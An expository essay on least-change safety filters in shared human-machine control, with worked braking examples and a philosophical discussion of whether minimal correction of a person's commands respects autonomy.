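# Minimal intervention as respect for human autonomy: should an AI change a person's commands as little as safety allows?

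## How a least-change safety filter works

In shared control, a person and an automated system both influence what a machine does. For example, lane-keeping software corrects a driver's steering, and other software keeps a robot arm clear of obstacles while a remote operator moves it. Because the person may command something that would end in a crash, many engineers add a safety filter, which checks each command and alters it if carrying it out could lead to a defined failure. A popular design, the least-change filter, replaces an unsafe command with the safe action closest to it. Designers often present this as a form of respect for the person in control. In *Safety with Agency*, for instance, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) argue that the filter they built for drivers in a racing simulator promotes human agency because its output stays as close as possible to the driver's own input.

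Whether staying close to a person's command amounts to respecting that person is a moral question, but it is hard to think about clearly without knowing what exactly the filter keeps close to what, and when. Explaining this takes a few definitions and some school physics.

### Commands, failures and the safe set

A command is what the person tells the system to do, such as a steering input, a joystick movement or, in some systems, a written instruction. Mathematically, a command to a vehicle or robot is a short list of numbers, such as the three for steering, throttle and brake in the racing simulator.

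There are several ways to combine a person's command with a machine's. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) models the input to the machine as the sum of the human command and the automation's contribution. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) instead have a robot arm aim for a weighted average of the pose the operator indicates and the pose a planning program proposes. Such blending alters commands even when nothing is dangerous, and it can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. If the operator means to pass a pillar on the left and the planner means to pass it on the right, the average goes into the pillar. Guler and colleagues therefore place a safety filter after the blend, but the filter tracks the blended pose, which may already be some distance from what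 the operator asked for. In the simpler case, which matters most here, the filter receives the person's command unaltered.

The filter also needs the system's state, which is the set of numbers, such as position and speed, that are enough to predict how the system will behave. The failure set contains the states that the designer has declared must never occur. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the examples of a car driving off the highway, a robotic prosthesis forcing its user's joint past its range of motion, and a drone falling out of the sky. In the racing simulator, the failures are leaving the track and touching another car. The filter offers no protection against failures that the designer leaves out.

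A state outside the failure set is safe only if the system can still avoid failure from there. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) says the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule when it is taken can still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable.

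A safe set is therefore a set of states that contains no failures and from every one of which the machine can act to stay inside the set forever. Whether a state belongs to the set depends on what the machine can do as well as where it is, so better brakes make the set larger. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the set for a small vehicle on a race track and found that it shrinks inward from the track's edges as speed rises, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn.

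Many sets satisfy this definition. One contains only the states in which a robot is motionless and touching nothing. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot that never moves never collides, though some customers may not want one. The largest is the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which failure is still avoidable. In each of these states, at least one action preserves safety. Engineers can seldom compute this set exactly for complicated machines (Hsu and colleagues put the limit of the standard numerical method at about six continuous variables), so they use a smaller set or a learned approximation.

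### The rule as a formula

Hsu and colleagues divide the work of every safety filter into monitoring, which determines whether a command threatens safety, and intervention, which does something about it. The source of the command makes no difference to the machinery. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the commands may come from a human operator or from another computer program, and the filter has the same two objectives in either case: to enforce safety, and to keep the executed action as close as possible to the desired one so long as this does not conflict with safety. In symbols:

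$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u\in U}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{human}}\rVert^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x,u)\in S$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $u_{\text{human}}$ is the person's command, and $U$ is the range of actions that the machine can physically perform. The expression $f(x,u)$ stands for the state that results from taking action $u$ in state $x$, and $S$ is the safe set. The formula picks, out of all the actions that leave the system in the safe set, the one with the smallest squared distance to the command. To get that distance, subtract the command from the action number by number, square each difference and add up the squares. (Other deviation measures are possible, and they can select a different action.)

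If the command is already safe, the filter passes it unchanged, because no other action is closer to the command than the command itself. If the command is unsafe, the filter replaces it with the closest safe action. That action lies on the border between safe and unsafe actions, because the filter moves the command only as far as it must to make it safe.

For a large class of machines, the safety condition is linear in the action. Finding the smallest safe change is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. If the machine's inputs also have no limits, Wang and colleagues show that an explicit formula gives the answer. It adds a correction to the original command in the direction that improves the safety margin fastest. The correction is just large enough to satisfy the condition, so it is zero when the command is already safe.

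A last-resort filter monitors the system in the same way but intervenes more crudely. It leaves the person's commands unchanged until the system reaches the edge of the maximal safe set, then replaces them with a fallback action, typically the one that steers hardest away from the failure set. The fallback doesn't depend on what the person asked for, so a driver who was already braking gently gets the same response as one who had the throttle to the floor. If the person keeps pressing towards the boundary, control can switch rapidly between the command and the fallback, an effect known as chatter.

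Engineers also use the term "least restrictive" filter, which does not mean the same thing as a least-change filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a filter as least restrictive if it intervenes when, and only when, the command would make the system immediately leave the maximal safe set. The replacement can be any safe action. Engineers usually apply the label to last-resort filters, but a least-change filter also meets the definition if it uses the maximal safe set and has no constraint beyond the one in the formula.

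### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second straight towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second each second (5 m/s²). The car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, here 100 / 10, or 10 metres. The failure set is contact with the wall. The maximal safe set contains every combination of speed and distance from which the car can stop in time by braking as hard as it can. Suppose also that each command lasts one second and that the driver touches no pedal, so the car rolls on at constant speed.

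If the wall is 20 metres away, then after one second of rolling the car will be 10 metres from it and will need exactly 10 metres to stop. The car is then on the edge of the safe set but still inside it, so the command is safe and both kinds of filter let it through.

Now let the wall be 18 metres away. After a second of rolling, the car would be 8 metres from the wall and would need 10. The command is unsafe and both filters intervene. A last-resort filter applies the brakes at their full 5 m/s². A least-change filter looks for the gentlest braking that keeps a stop possible. If the car brakes at a rate $b$ for one second, its speed falls to $10-b$ and it ends up $8+b/2$ metres from the wall. It can still stop from there if

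$$\frac{(10-b)^2}{10}\le 8+\frac{b}{2}$$

and the smallest $b$ that satisfies this is about 0.83 m/s², roughly a sixth of what the brakes can do. The three possible outcomes after that one second look like this:

| From 18 m at 10 m/s | Braking (m/s²) | Speed after 1 s (m/s) | Distance to wall (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Least-change filter | 0.83 | 9.17 | 8.41 | 8.41 |
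| Last-resort filter | 5 | 5 | 10.5 | 2.5 |

By the formula's measure, the least-change filter has intervened far less. But its car now needs all of its remaining 8.41 metres of road to stop. It is on the edge of the safe set, where full braking is the only safe action, so the filter has no other action to choose. The other car, after a much larger intervention, has 8 metres to spare. The formula compares actions only for the present second, so finding out which driver has had more braking imposed by the time the car stops takes a separate calculation.

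The example also shows why the monitor has to test the state that a command leads to. At 18 metres the car is still inside the safe set, with 8 metres to spare. A filter that checked only the current state would let the driver continue, and a second later the crash would be unavoidable. Oh and colleagues define their last-resort filter by the current state, but their simulator accepts a new command 30 times a second, so a car at this speed travels only about 33 centimetres between commands.

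Many least-change filters in use have a stricter constraint than the one in the formula. They require the next state to be safe and also limit how quickly the safety margin may shrink. In the racing filter, the margin after each step must be at least a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the margin before it, where the designer chooses $\gamma$ from 0 up to but not including 1. For the car and the wall, a natural margin is the number of metres that would remain if the driver braked fully at once. When the car is 20 metres from the wall, the margin is 10 metres. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the plain rule, and the filter lets the command through. Setting it to one half means that at least 5 metres of margin must remain after the next second, so the filter brakes at about 2.2 m/s². This is still the smallest change the constraint allows, but the constraint has made the filter intervene earlier than safety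 strictly required, since rolling on would also have been safe.

### Where such filters are in use

The best-known filter with a human at the controls is a last-resort system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. It predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, at nearly the last moment, performs the same manoeuvre every time: it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is an easy case because an unconscious pilot has no wishes at that moment for a filter to stay close to, but the system also flies with pilots who are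 awake.

Least-change filters have spread across robotics. Hobbs and colleagues list uses in lane keeping, walking exoskeletons, robotic grasping, aircraft collision avoidance and a motorized cycle for rehabilitation. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a related design, the predictive filter, on a driver-assistance task. A predictive filter searches at every moment for a short plan that ends in a state known to be safe. The version that Hsu and colleagues describe compares only the first action of each plan with the command, and chooses the plan where the two are closest.

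In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), an operator in a headset moves the arms of a humanoid robot near live electrical equipment, and a filter keeps the tool at least 5 centimetres from a set of boxes around constrained objects. Safe commands pass unchanged, and the filter alters unsafe ones as little as possible. The engineers had to add provisions for cases that this rule does not cover. If the computer finds no acceptable action, the arm stays where it is. If the tool has reached the boundary and the operator still pushes towards an object, the system stops adjusting commands and returns the arm to its starting pose. Work then resumes only after a recalibration and an explicit order from the operator. This second provision overrides a persistent operator far more than the least-change rule would.

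### Two demands in one rule

"Change the command as little as safety allows" combines two demands that the formula handles separately. The first is to intervene only when safety requires it. The constraint sets that threshold through the choice of safe set and any extra limit on how fast the margin may shrink. The second is to change the command as little as possible once an intervention is due, which the formula expresses as a distance to minimize.

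A filter can meet one of these demands and fail the other. At 18 metres, the last-resort filter intervenes only because it must, but it brakes six times harder than it needs to. The filter with $\gamma$ at one half makes the smallest correction its constraint permits, but it corrects a driver who was not about to lose the chance to stop. Either filter could reasonably be described as interfering minimally. An argument for leaving people alone until the last safe moment therefore does not directly support small corrections, and someone who defends small corrections still has to justify when they begin.

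## Why changing commands least is said to respect autonomy

Oh and colleagues claim that their racing filter promotes the driver's agency, but agency is only part of what people mean by autonomy. *Design for Human Autonomy*, a white paper from Delft University of Technology (Pesch, van de Poel and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three conceptions of autonomy. Agency is the ability to make intentional decisions and control one's own actions, freedom is the ability to choose without outside interference, and responsibility is the ability to give reasons for one's choices.

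Staying near the driver's input obviously leaves her some control over the car. To say that it also respects her is to say something about what others may and may not do to her, and that takes an argument. Laid out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. A competent person has a claim to direct their own conduct.
2. Altering the person's command overrides that claim.
3. A larger alteration overrides it more.
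4. Safety can justify some alteration.
5. Therefore a filter should alter a command only when safety requires it, and by no more than safety requires.

In this argument, the only reason to prefer gentler braking is the premise that larger alterations are worse. Someone who rejects that premise but accepts the others still has a reason to leave commands alone until safety is at stake. But when the car is 18 metres from the wall, they have no reason to prefer braking at 0.83 m/s² to braking at 5 m/s², because they regard both as overriding the driver equally.

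### Mill's liberty principle

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known statement of a person's claim to direct their own conduct. Mill held that society may use force against a mature adult only to prevent harm to others. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), points out that this combines two principles. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason for compulsion. The second is that a person's own good is never a good enough reason to compel them.

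Safety filters can mix protection against harming others with protection against harming oneself. In the racing simulator, the formula treats touching another car and leaving the track as identical failures. Mill would have distinguished them, because stopping a driver from hitting someone else prevents harm to others, while keeping her from sliding off an empty track protects her from herself. It is therefore much easier to accept altering a person's commands for safety when other people are in danger than when only the person giving them is at risk.

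Dworkin avoids the difficulty by appealing to consent. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later request for release, so they did him no wrong by holding him to that order. Where nobody has given such an order, Dworkin asks what fully rational people would agree to in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own lapses. He thinks they would accept some protection against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, a description that fits most crashes at speed. A driver who switches on lane keeping has done more or less what Odysseus did. For a driver whose employer installed it, only the insurance argument is left, and that is weaker because it appeals to an agreement nobody made. Dworkin also thinks people are entitled to take some very great risks with their own lives, and he does not want a rule to forbid activities such as sports-car racing.

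The argument also assumes that the person is competent. Mill excluded children, and Dworkin explains that they lack some of the emotional and cognitive capacities needed for fully rational decisions. How competent an adult must be is partly a question of values. Freyenhagen, in *Autonomy's Substance*, argues that autonomy must have substantive content if it is the basis for deciding who receives the full set of liberal rights. Filters of the kind described so far don't test for competence, so they correct a drunk driver and a sober one by the same formula.

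People must qualify for a licence before they drive. Pesch and colleagues, who take the example from the philosopher Joel Anderson, describe the licence as an entrance condition, after which people are free to drive where they want. The premise is therefore reasonable for ordinary drivers. It fits less well with someone who operates a robot at work, because the robot and the task both belong to an employer, so the operator has only a limited claim to direct the machine.

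### Reasons that depend on facts

Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. The longer one is about consequences. People know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and they care more about their own welfare, so when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, Mill writes, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly and in the wrong place." The other argument is about what it means to be a person. On this view, being able to choose is good whether or not the choice is wise, and coercing people for their own good denies their standing as independent agents.

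When applied to filters, the argument from consequences supports the least-change rule for two reasons unrelated to respect. The person usually knows her own aims better than the machine does, and small changes limit the damage when the machine is wrong. Both claims may be true, but they are factual claims that can hold for some machines and not others. Mill himself made exceptions, such as when people make an irrevocable decision, without experience to go on, about what will be best for them in the distant future. He thought people were poor judges of their own interest in such cases. Dworkin concludes that this line of argument can establish a fairly weak presumption against interference, but never an absolute ban.

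The claim about knowledge supports minimal intervention less than it seems to. A driver knows where she is going and why, which is a strong reason to let her choose the destination and the route. But the filter corrects her on braking distances, and knowing her own goals is a poor reason to defer to her about those. She may well not know that she needs 10 metres to stop and has only 8, whereas a filter with a good distance sensor can calculate this.

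The claim about error is also only partly true, because small changes limit the damage from false alarms but add to it when a filter underestimates a danger. Suppose a sensor reports a wall that isn't there. A least-change filter brakes lightly, while a last-resort filter brakes as hard as the car can, perhaps with a lorry close behind. Now suppose the wall is real, but the brakes are slightly worn and manage only 4.5 m/s² instead of the 5 used in the filter's calculations. Both filters step in at 18 metres, as before. The last-resort filter brakes hard from the start and stops the car almost 7 metres short of the wall. The least-change filter slows the car gently at first, and even with full braking after that, the car hits the wall at nearly 3 metres per second. The case for small changes therefore depends on which mistake is more likely and which does more harm.

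A system designed mainly to avoid false alarms can fail to act in a real emergency. *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) describes how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software detected her six seconds before the impact. To avoid unnecessary braking, however, the design suppressed emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened, and the driver was not paying adequate attention. A computer was giving the commands, so leaving them unchanged did not protect anyone's autonomy, but a filter for human drivers faces the same trade-off between needless interventions and missed dangers.

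The argument from respect does not depend on how much the filter knows or how often it errs. If a filter never made a mistake and had a complete and correct model of the driver's aims, the arguments from knowledge and error would disappear, but many people would still think she had a claim to drive the car herself. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, mentions the widely held view that a physician must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-sustaining treatment, even if the treatment would decidedly be in the patient's best interests. (He then sets this view aside because his subject is what autonomy contributes to well-being.) On that view, improving the treatment does not weaken the patient's claim to refuse it.

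### Commands, plans and aims

If a pedestrian steps into the road without noticing a car and a passer-by drags her back, the passer-by has changed her action about as much as possible. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that this does not violate her autonomy. If he is right, changing what someone does doesn't always override them.

Hooker starts from the idea that to act is to do something for reasons, so every decision is conditional. The pedestrian's decision is to cross if she wants to catch a bus, the stop is on the other side and no cars are coming. Hooker calls this conditional decision an action plan, and he takes respect for autonomy to mean not interfering with other people's action plans, provided those plans are ethical. He bases this on consistency. If I override someone for certain reasons, that person could have the same reasons for overriding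 me, so I would be endorsing the violation of my own autonomy. Since a car is coming, the conditions for crossing in the pedestrian's plan are not met, and pulling her back is consistent with it.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, turn this into a formal test. Let the passer-by have reasons $R$ for action $A$, and let the pedestrian have reasons $Q$ for action $B$. In slightly simplified notation, their plans are consistent if

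$$\Diamond\,P(A\text{ and }B)\quad\text{or}\quad\Diamond\,\text{not-}P(R\text{ and }Q)$$

Here $P$ means that the two things in brackets are physically possible together, and $\Diamond$ means that the passer-by can rationally believe what follows it. The formula is true if the passer-by can rationally believe that both actions could happen together, or that the two sets of reasons could never apply together. Crossing and being held back can't happen together, so the part of the formula about actions is false. But the pedestrian's reasons include "no car is coming" and the passer-by's include "a car is coming", so the two sets of reasons can never apply together and the plans are consistent.

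The same test works for the car and the wall. Most drivers who roll towards a wall with their feet off the pedals have a plan like "keep rolling while there is room to stop". At 18 metres there is about to be no room, the plan no longer tells them to roll, and a filter that brakes does not interfere with it. Now take a stunt driver who fully intends to hit the wall, which is made of foam. Her plan does tell her to keep rolling, and braking defeats it. Both drivers have given the same command, since neither has touched a pedal, and the filter receives the same numbers from each. So the premise that altering a command overrides a person is true of the stunt driver and false of the mistaken one, and nothing in the least-change formula distinguishes them. (Philosophers draw a related line between soft and hard paternalism, according to whether the choice that someone interferes with was informed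 and voluntary.)

Consent can make the test easier to pass. Kim and colleagues treat informed consent to a risk of interference as another condition in the person's plan. If a driver knowingly turns on a filter, her plan becomes something like "steer this way, unless the filter corrects me", so a correction is part of what she decided.

One reason to be wary of this account as a guide for filters is that its test is lenient. Kim and colleagues discuss a driver who can avoid killing a pedestrian only by braking suddenly, with another car close behind. They hold that braking does not violate the autonomy of the person behind, because the driver can rationally believe that a collision might not happen, even if one is likely. That seems right when the pedestrian would otherwise almost certainly die. But if the mere possibility of compatibility is enough to pass the test, a filter could also brake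 violently in heavy traffic for a much smaller reason.

The other reason comes from Dworkin, who describes a tradition of arguing that when we coerce people, we do only what they would do if they were fully rational, and so don't really interfere with them. He thinks this is dangerous and sees nothing to gain by hiding the fact that we are interfering. Hooker's version is much more modest, because it relies on conditions the person has actually built into a decision. But a machine receives only joystick positions and pedal pressures, so someone has to supply the conditions. A designer who assumes that every driver's plan includes "provided this is safe" overlooks stunt drivers, whose plans don't include that condition.

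A person's command serves a plan, and the plan serves an aim. A driver's command might be to turn the wheel to the right, her plan to take the next side street if it is clear, and her aim to reach the hospital at the end of it. Suppose a cyclist she hasn't seen is crossing the mouth of the side street. A filter could straighten the wheel by a few degrees, so that the car avoids the cyclist but also misses the turning. Or it could brake hard for two seconds, let the cyclist pass and leave her to make the turn. By many measures of the distance between actions, straightening the wheel changes her command less, but it is worse for her plan and her aim. If the side street turned out to be closed, a machine that put her aim first would abandon her plan and take her to the hospital by another road.

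In the literature on designing technology around human values, as Pesch and colleagues summarize it, autonomy is a person's ability to decide, plan and act in ways that support their own goals. This definition suggests that a filter should respect plans and aims over single movements of a wheel. But the machine receives commands directly, while it has to infer plans and aims, and the designer's own idea of what people ought to want can influence that inference. Pesch and colleagues cite a criticism of technologies meant to help disabled people live as much as possible like everyone else. Such designs can impose a standard of normality on users who have developed other ways of doing things and want to keep them. A powered wheelchair could do this by smoothing its user's unusual steering into a conventional path.

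### Whether a larger change overrides a person more

The closest precedent for the premise about size is in the last paragraph of Dworkin's essay, which proposes a principle of the least restrictive alternative. Under this principle, if society can achieve the desired end without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at great expense or inconvenience. Dworkin wants to minimize intervention because he distrusts lawmakers. He says rational people know how much ignorance, ill will and stupidity lawmakers are capable of, and he cites the history of American drug legislation. This is a version of the argument from error, so it gives less reason to limit a filter with a good record than a legislature with a bad one.

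Dworkin does think some restrictions are worse than others, but he ranks them by how much the person loses. He asks whether a restriction stops an activity altogether or only limits it, and how large a part the activity plays in the person's life. A law that makes people wear seat belts is trivial by this standard, while a ban on mountain climbing could take away something central to how a person sees themselves. In driving, this standard can easily reverse the ranking that a distance formula gives. A commuter loses very little when the car makes a hard stop before a wall. A racing driver would lose most of what she came for if a correction of two or three degrees spoiled every attempt to overtake.

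*Snakes and Ladders* (Dawson, 2016) traces the legal idea of the least restrictive alternative to American mental health law, which governs compulsory treatment. Dworkin mentions a District of Columbia statute that let the authorities confine people whose mental illness made them likely to injure themselves or others. The idea then spread from mental health law to public health, where Dawson finds two readings of it. Larry Gostin, a scholar of health law, holds that officials should first set the health objective and then choose the least intrusive of the measures that best achieve it. Ross Upshur, a public health ethicist, holds that they should start with the least coercive measure and move to harsher ones only when milder ones have failed.

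A least-change filter follows Gostin's reading, because the constraint fixes the objective and the distance formula then picks the mildest means. Dawson has two complaints about this reading. The first is that officials can change the objective when they want a more restrictive policy. A filter's designer can do the same with $\gamma$, the limit on how fast the safety margin may shrink. Tightening this limit makes the filter step in earlier, and each correction still counts as the smallest one allowed. Dawson's second complaint is that the test becomes trivial once the objective is fixed, since nobody would want to restrict people more than the objective needs. This is less convincing for filters, because last-resort filters do restrict people more than the objective needs, and engineers have good reasons for building them, such as the wider margin they leave if the brakes are worn.

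Upshur's reading would suit a system that warns first, corrects gently if the warning fails, and takes over only if the correction fails too. Such a system needs enough time for each measure to fail before it tries the next. A warning would not have helped the F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn.

The best-known ranking of interventions by how much they intrude is the intervention ladder, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics devised for British health policy in *Public health: ethical issues* (2007). On the lowest of its eight rungs, the government does nothing or simply monitors the situation. On the rungs above, in order, it provides information, enables choices (for example by building cycle lanes), changes defaults, offers incentives, imposes disincentives, restricts choice and, at the top, eliminates it, as when it isolates patients with an infectious disease. Higher rungs need stronger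 justification. The Council adds that doing nothing also needs a justification, because it is itself a value judgement and may lead to deaths, as having no speed limits might. So a filter needs a justification for letting a command through as well as for changing one.

Dawson objects that no clear metric puts the rungs in order. A cycle lane sits above a leaflet on the ladder, but it takes no liberty from anyone and may give people a new choice. It is also unclear why taxing tobacco should intrude more than paying smokers to quit. The ladder measures only liberty, and Dawson thinks policy has to weigh liberty against fairness and well-being. Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) observes that a policy's place on the ladder also reflects how much effort it demands from the people it is supposed to help, so a smoking ban in public places can do more for disadvantaged groups than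 health warnings do.

Griffiths and West (2015), in *A balanced intervention ladder*, go further and argue that the original ladder wrongly assumes people have the most autonomy when nobody intervenes. They propose a two-sided ladder, on which an intervention can add to autonomy as well as subtract from it, and argue that some interventions belong on the positive side even on Mill's own view of liberty. If that is right, less intervention does not always mean more autonomy. It is less certain how far this applies to filters. A cycle lane adds an option and leaves the others in place, whereas a filter replaces an action that someone has chosen. To show that a replacement adds to a person's autonomy, one has to appeal to something beyond the command, such as a plan that the replacement rescues or the later choices that a crash would have taken away. Dworkin allows for this when he says that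 people would most readily consent to paternalism that preserves and enhances their ability to consider and carry out their own decisions.

Other writers who want interference kept small mean something other than distance. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics asks public health programmes to minimize interventions that lack individual consent, and those that people find unduly intrusive and in conflict with important personal values. Hooker requires coercion to be minimal, by which he means that it must prevent nothing beyond the unethical behaviour it targets. He would allow someone to grab a mugger's arm, but not to tie up and gag a person who is about to falsify a tax form, because that would also prevent many innocent acts. On this view, whether an intervention is minimal depends on how many actions it blocks, rather than on how long or forceful it is.

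The medical case raises another problem for the premise. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion and the doctor gives her half of one, the doctor has not half respected her refusal. Some claims are against having a thing done at all, and doing a little of it violates them just as doing a lot does. Interference can still be more or less serious, since holding someone's arm for a second is plainly less serious than locking them up for a week. But the week is worse because of how long it lasts and how much of the person's life it blocks, and the squared difference between two steering angles measures neither.

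A defender of least-change filters could reply that the distance between the driver's command and the filter's action is a stand-in for how much the filter interferes with her plans. If the filter receives a steering angle and no information about those plans, the safe action closest to her command will often be the one that blocks least of what she is trying to do. That seems true on an open road, where a slightly different angle takes the car to a slightly different place, but it is false at a junction, where a few degrees decide which road the car ends up on. Respect for autonomy is a reason not to interfere without good reason, whatever the machine's abilities. But it supports the smallest change only where small differences in a command make small differences to the person's plans, and designers have to check whether that holds for each machine and each task.

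## Drawing the line between safe and unsafe

A least-change filter keeps its corrections small, but the safe set determines which commands it corrects. Suppose a designer defines coming within 5 metres of a wall as a failure. A driver then cannot park beside the wall, because the filter stops the car 5 metres away however slowly she approaches. Each correction is the smallest the constraint allows, yet together they prevent her from parking there. Minimizing the corrections doesn't remove this restriction, because the filter chooses only among actions that keep the car inside the safe set.

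### How designers build the safe set

The designer first chooses the failures, then models the machine, assumes what other people and the surroundings may do, and usually adds a margin for error. Only then does a computer work out the states from which the machine can still avoid failure. For this last step, Oh and colleagues start from a standard recursion, which gives every state $x$ a number $V(x)$, called its safety value:

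$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u\in U}V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the margin between the state $x$ and failure, and it is negative if the failure has already happened. For the car and the wall, $g(x)$ can be the distance to the wall in metres. As before, $U$ is the range of actions the machine can perform, and $f(x,u)$ is the state that results from taking action $u$ in state $x$. The "max" picks the action with the best future, and the "min" keeps the smaller of the present and future margins. $V(x)$ is therefore the smallest margin the machine will have from now on if it acts as well as it can. The maximal safe set contains every state where $V(x)$ is zero or more.

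Because $V$ appears on both sides of the formula, the computer starts by setting $V$ equal to $g$, which counts every state short of the wall as safe, and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. Suppose a car is 8 metres from the wall, moving at 10 metres per second, and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its value starts at 8. The first pass covers one second of full braking, which would leave the car half a metre from the wall and still moving at 5 metres per second, so the value drops to 0.5. The second pass covers two seconds. By then the car would have stopped 2 metres past the front of the wall, so the value becomes −2 and the state is unsafe.

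The maximum is over all the actions the machine can take, whoever orders them, so a state counts as safe if the filter could still prevent the crash by taking over, even if the driver would never manage it herself. Which states count as safe also depends on what the filter can do. If it can brake but not swerve, it has to treat some states as unsafe even though a swerve would have saved the car. Hsu and colleagues note more generally that a filter with a more effective fallback manoeuvre can allow more freedom.

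So far the recursion assumes that the model predicts the machine's behaviour exactly. For uncertain conditions, Hsu and colleagues use a version with one more symbol:

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u\in U}\min_{d\in D}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

The new symbol $d$ stands for anything the machine doesn't control, such as wind, a worn motor or another person's movements, and $D$ is the range of these that the designer allows for. The inner "min" always selects the value of $d$ in that range that is worst for safety. Making $D$ larger can only shrink the safe set or leave it unchanged, because it adds possible values of $d$ without removing any.

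Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, apply this in a filter for human operators. Their controller changes the user's input as little as possible while keeping the next state in the safe set under every disturbance within an assumed bound. The designer fixes that bound before anyone uses the system, and a large bound can leave the user with much less freedom.

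### Twenty-one metres from the wall

Suppose instead that the car is 21 metres from the wall, again moving at 10 metres per second with the driver's feet off the pedals. If the designer assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s², the command passes, because after a second of rolling the car will be 11 metres from the wall and will need 10 to stop.

Suppose the designer instead assumes a wet road, on which the car can brake at only 4 m/s². Stopping from 10 metres per second then takes 12.5 metres, so the same command is unsafe. The filter looks for the smallest braking rate $b$ that satisfies

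$$\frac{(10-b)^2}{8}\le 11+\frac{b}{2}$$

and brakes at about 0.51 m/s². The driver has done nothing differently, and the rule for choosing a correction is the same. Adding the 5-metre buffer makes a larger difference:

| Designer's assumptions | Distance at which the filter starts correcting a rolling driver (m) | Braking imposed at 21 m (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes manage 5 m/s², no buffer | 20 | 0 |
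| Brakes manage 4 m/s², no buffer | 22.5 | 0.51 |
| Brakes manage 5 m/s², 5 m buffer | 25 | 1.72 |
| Brakes manage 4 m/s², 5 m buffer | 27.5 | 2.41 |

At 21 metres, a last-resort filter built on the first row would leave this driver alone, while a least-change filter built on the last row would brake at almost half the car's maximum on a dry road. The last-resort filter is the cruder rule, but it restricts her less here because its designer defined a larger safe set.

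The cautious assumption can prevent a crash. If the designer assumes a dry road and the road is wet, the car rolls to 11 metres, and even with full braking from there it hits the wall at about 3.5 metres per second. If the designer assumes a wet road and it is dry, the driver needlessly loses about half a metre per second of speed. For a designer who can't tell wet roads from dry ones, assuming 4 m/s² looks sensible in this example. But it restricts drivers needlessly on every dry day, and it prevents a crash only on a wet day when the driver fails to brake in time. Before the recursion runs, the designer has to make a value judgment about how many needless corrections to accept to avoid one crash.

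Better information can sometimes remove the conflict. *Human-AI Safety* and the other works on filters mostly treat restriction as something uncertainty makes necessary, and an experiment on self-driving cars in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) shows that much of that uncertainty can come from the design. The researchers placed obstacles in the lane next to the car's own. The obstacles were not in the way, and none of the tested systems hit one. But a safety layer with no information about lanes treated some of them as critical because they were close, and braked. When the researchers gave it lane markings detected by another part of the software, it mostly just released the throttle. The car completed much more of its routes, and the researchers report that it kept the same safety guarantees.

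The argument from respect allows a filter to alter a command when safety requires it. An emergency stop for an obstacle in another lane is necessary only because the filter lacks data on where the lanes are. If a designer could easily supply that data, its absence is a poor reason to override a person's command.

### What other people might do

The assumptions that restrict people most are often about what other people will do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car surrounded by others on a busy road can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will crash into it. If a designer lets $D$ include everything the other drivers could physically do, the car is outside the safe set just by being in traffic.

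Less extreme assumptions can still rule out normal driving. A driver who keeps a two-second gap on a motorway at 30 metres per second is 60 metres behind the car in front. If that car can brake no harder than hers, and she (or the filter) reacts at once, she can always stop behind it. But if the designer assumes that the car in front might stop dead, perhaps by hitting something, she needs her full stopping distance, which is 90 metres if she brakes at 5 m/s². The filter would make her fall back another 30 metres. In ordinary traffic, another car would move into the space, and she would have to fall back again.

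Hsu and colleagues describe this happening to autonomous robots and cars. Early social robots were prone to the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot surrounded by people could find no movement that counted as safe, so it stayed still. Some prototype self-driving cars failed to find a safe opening on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

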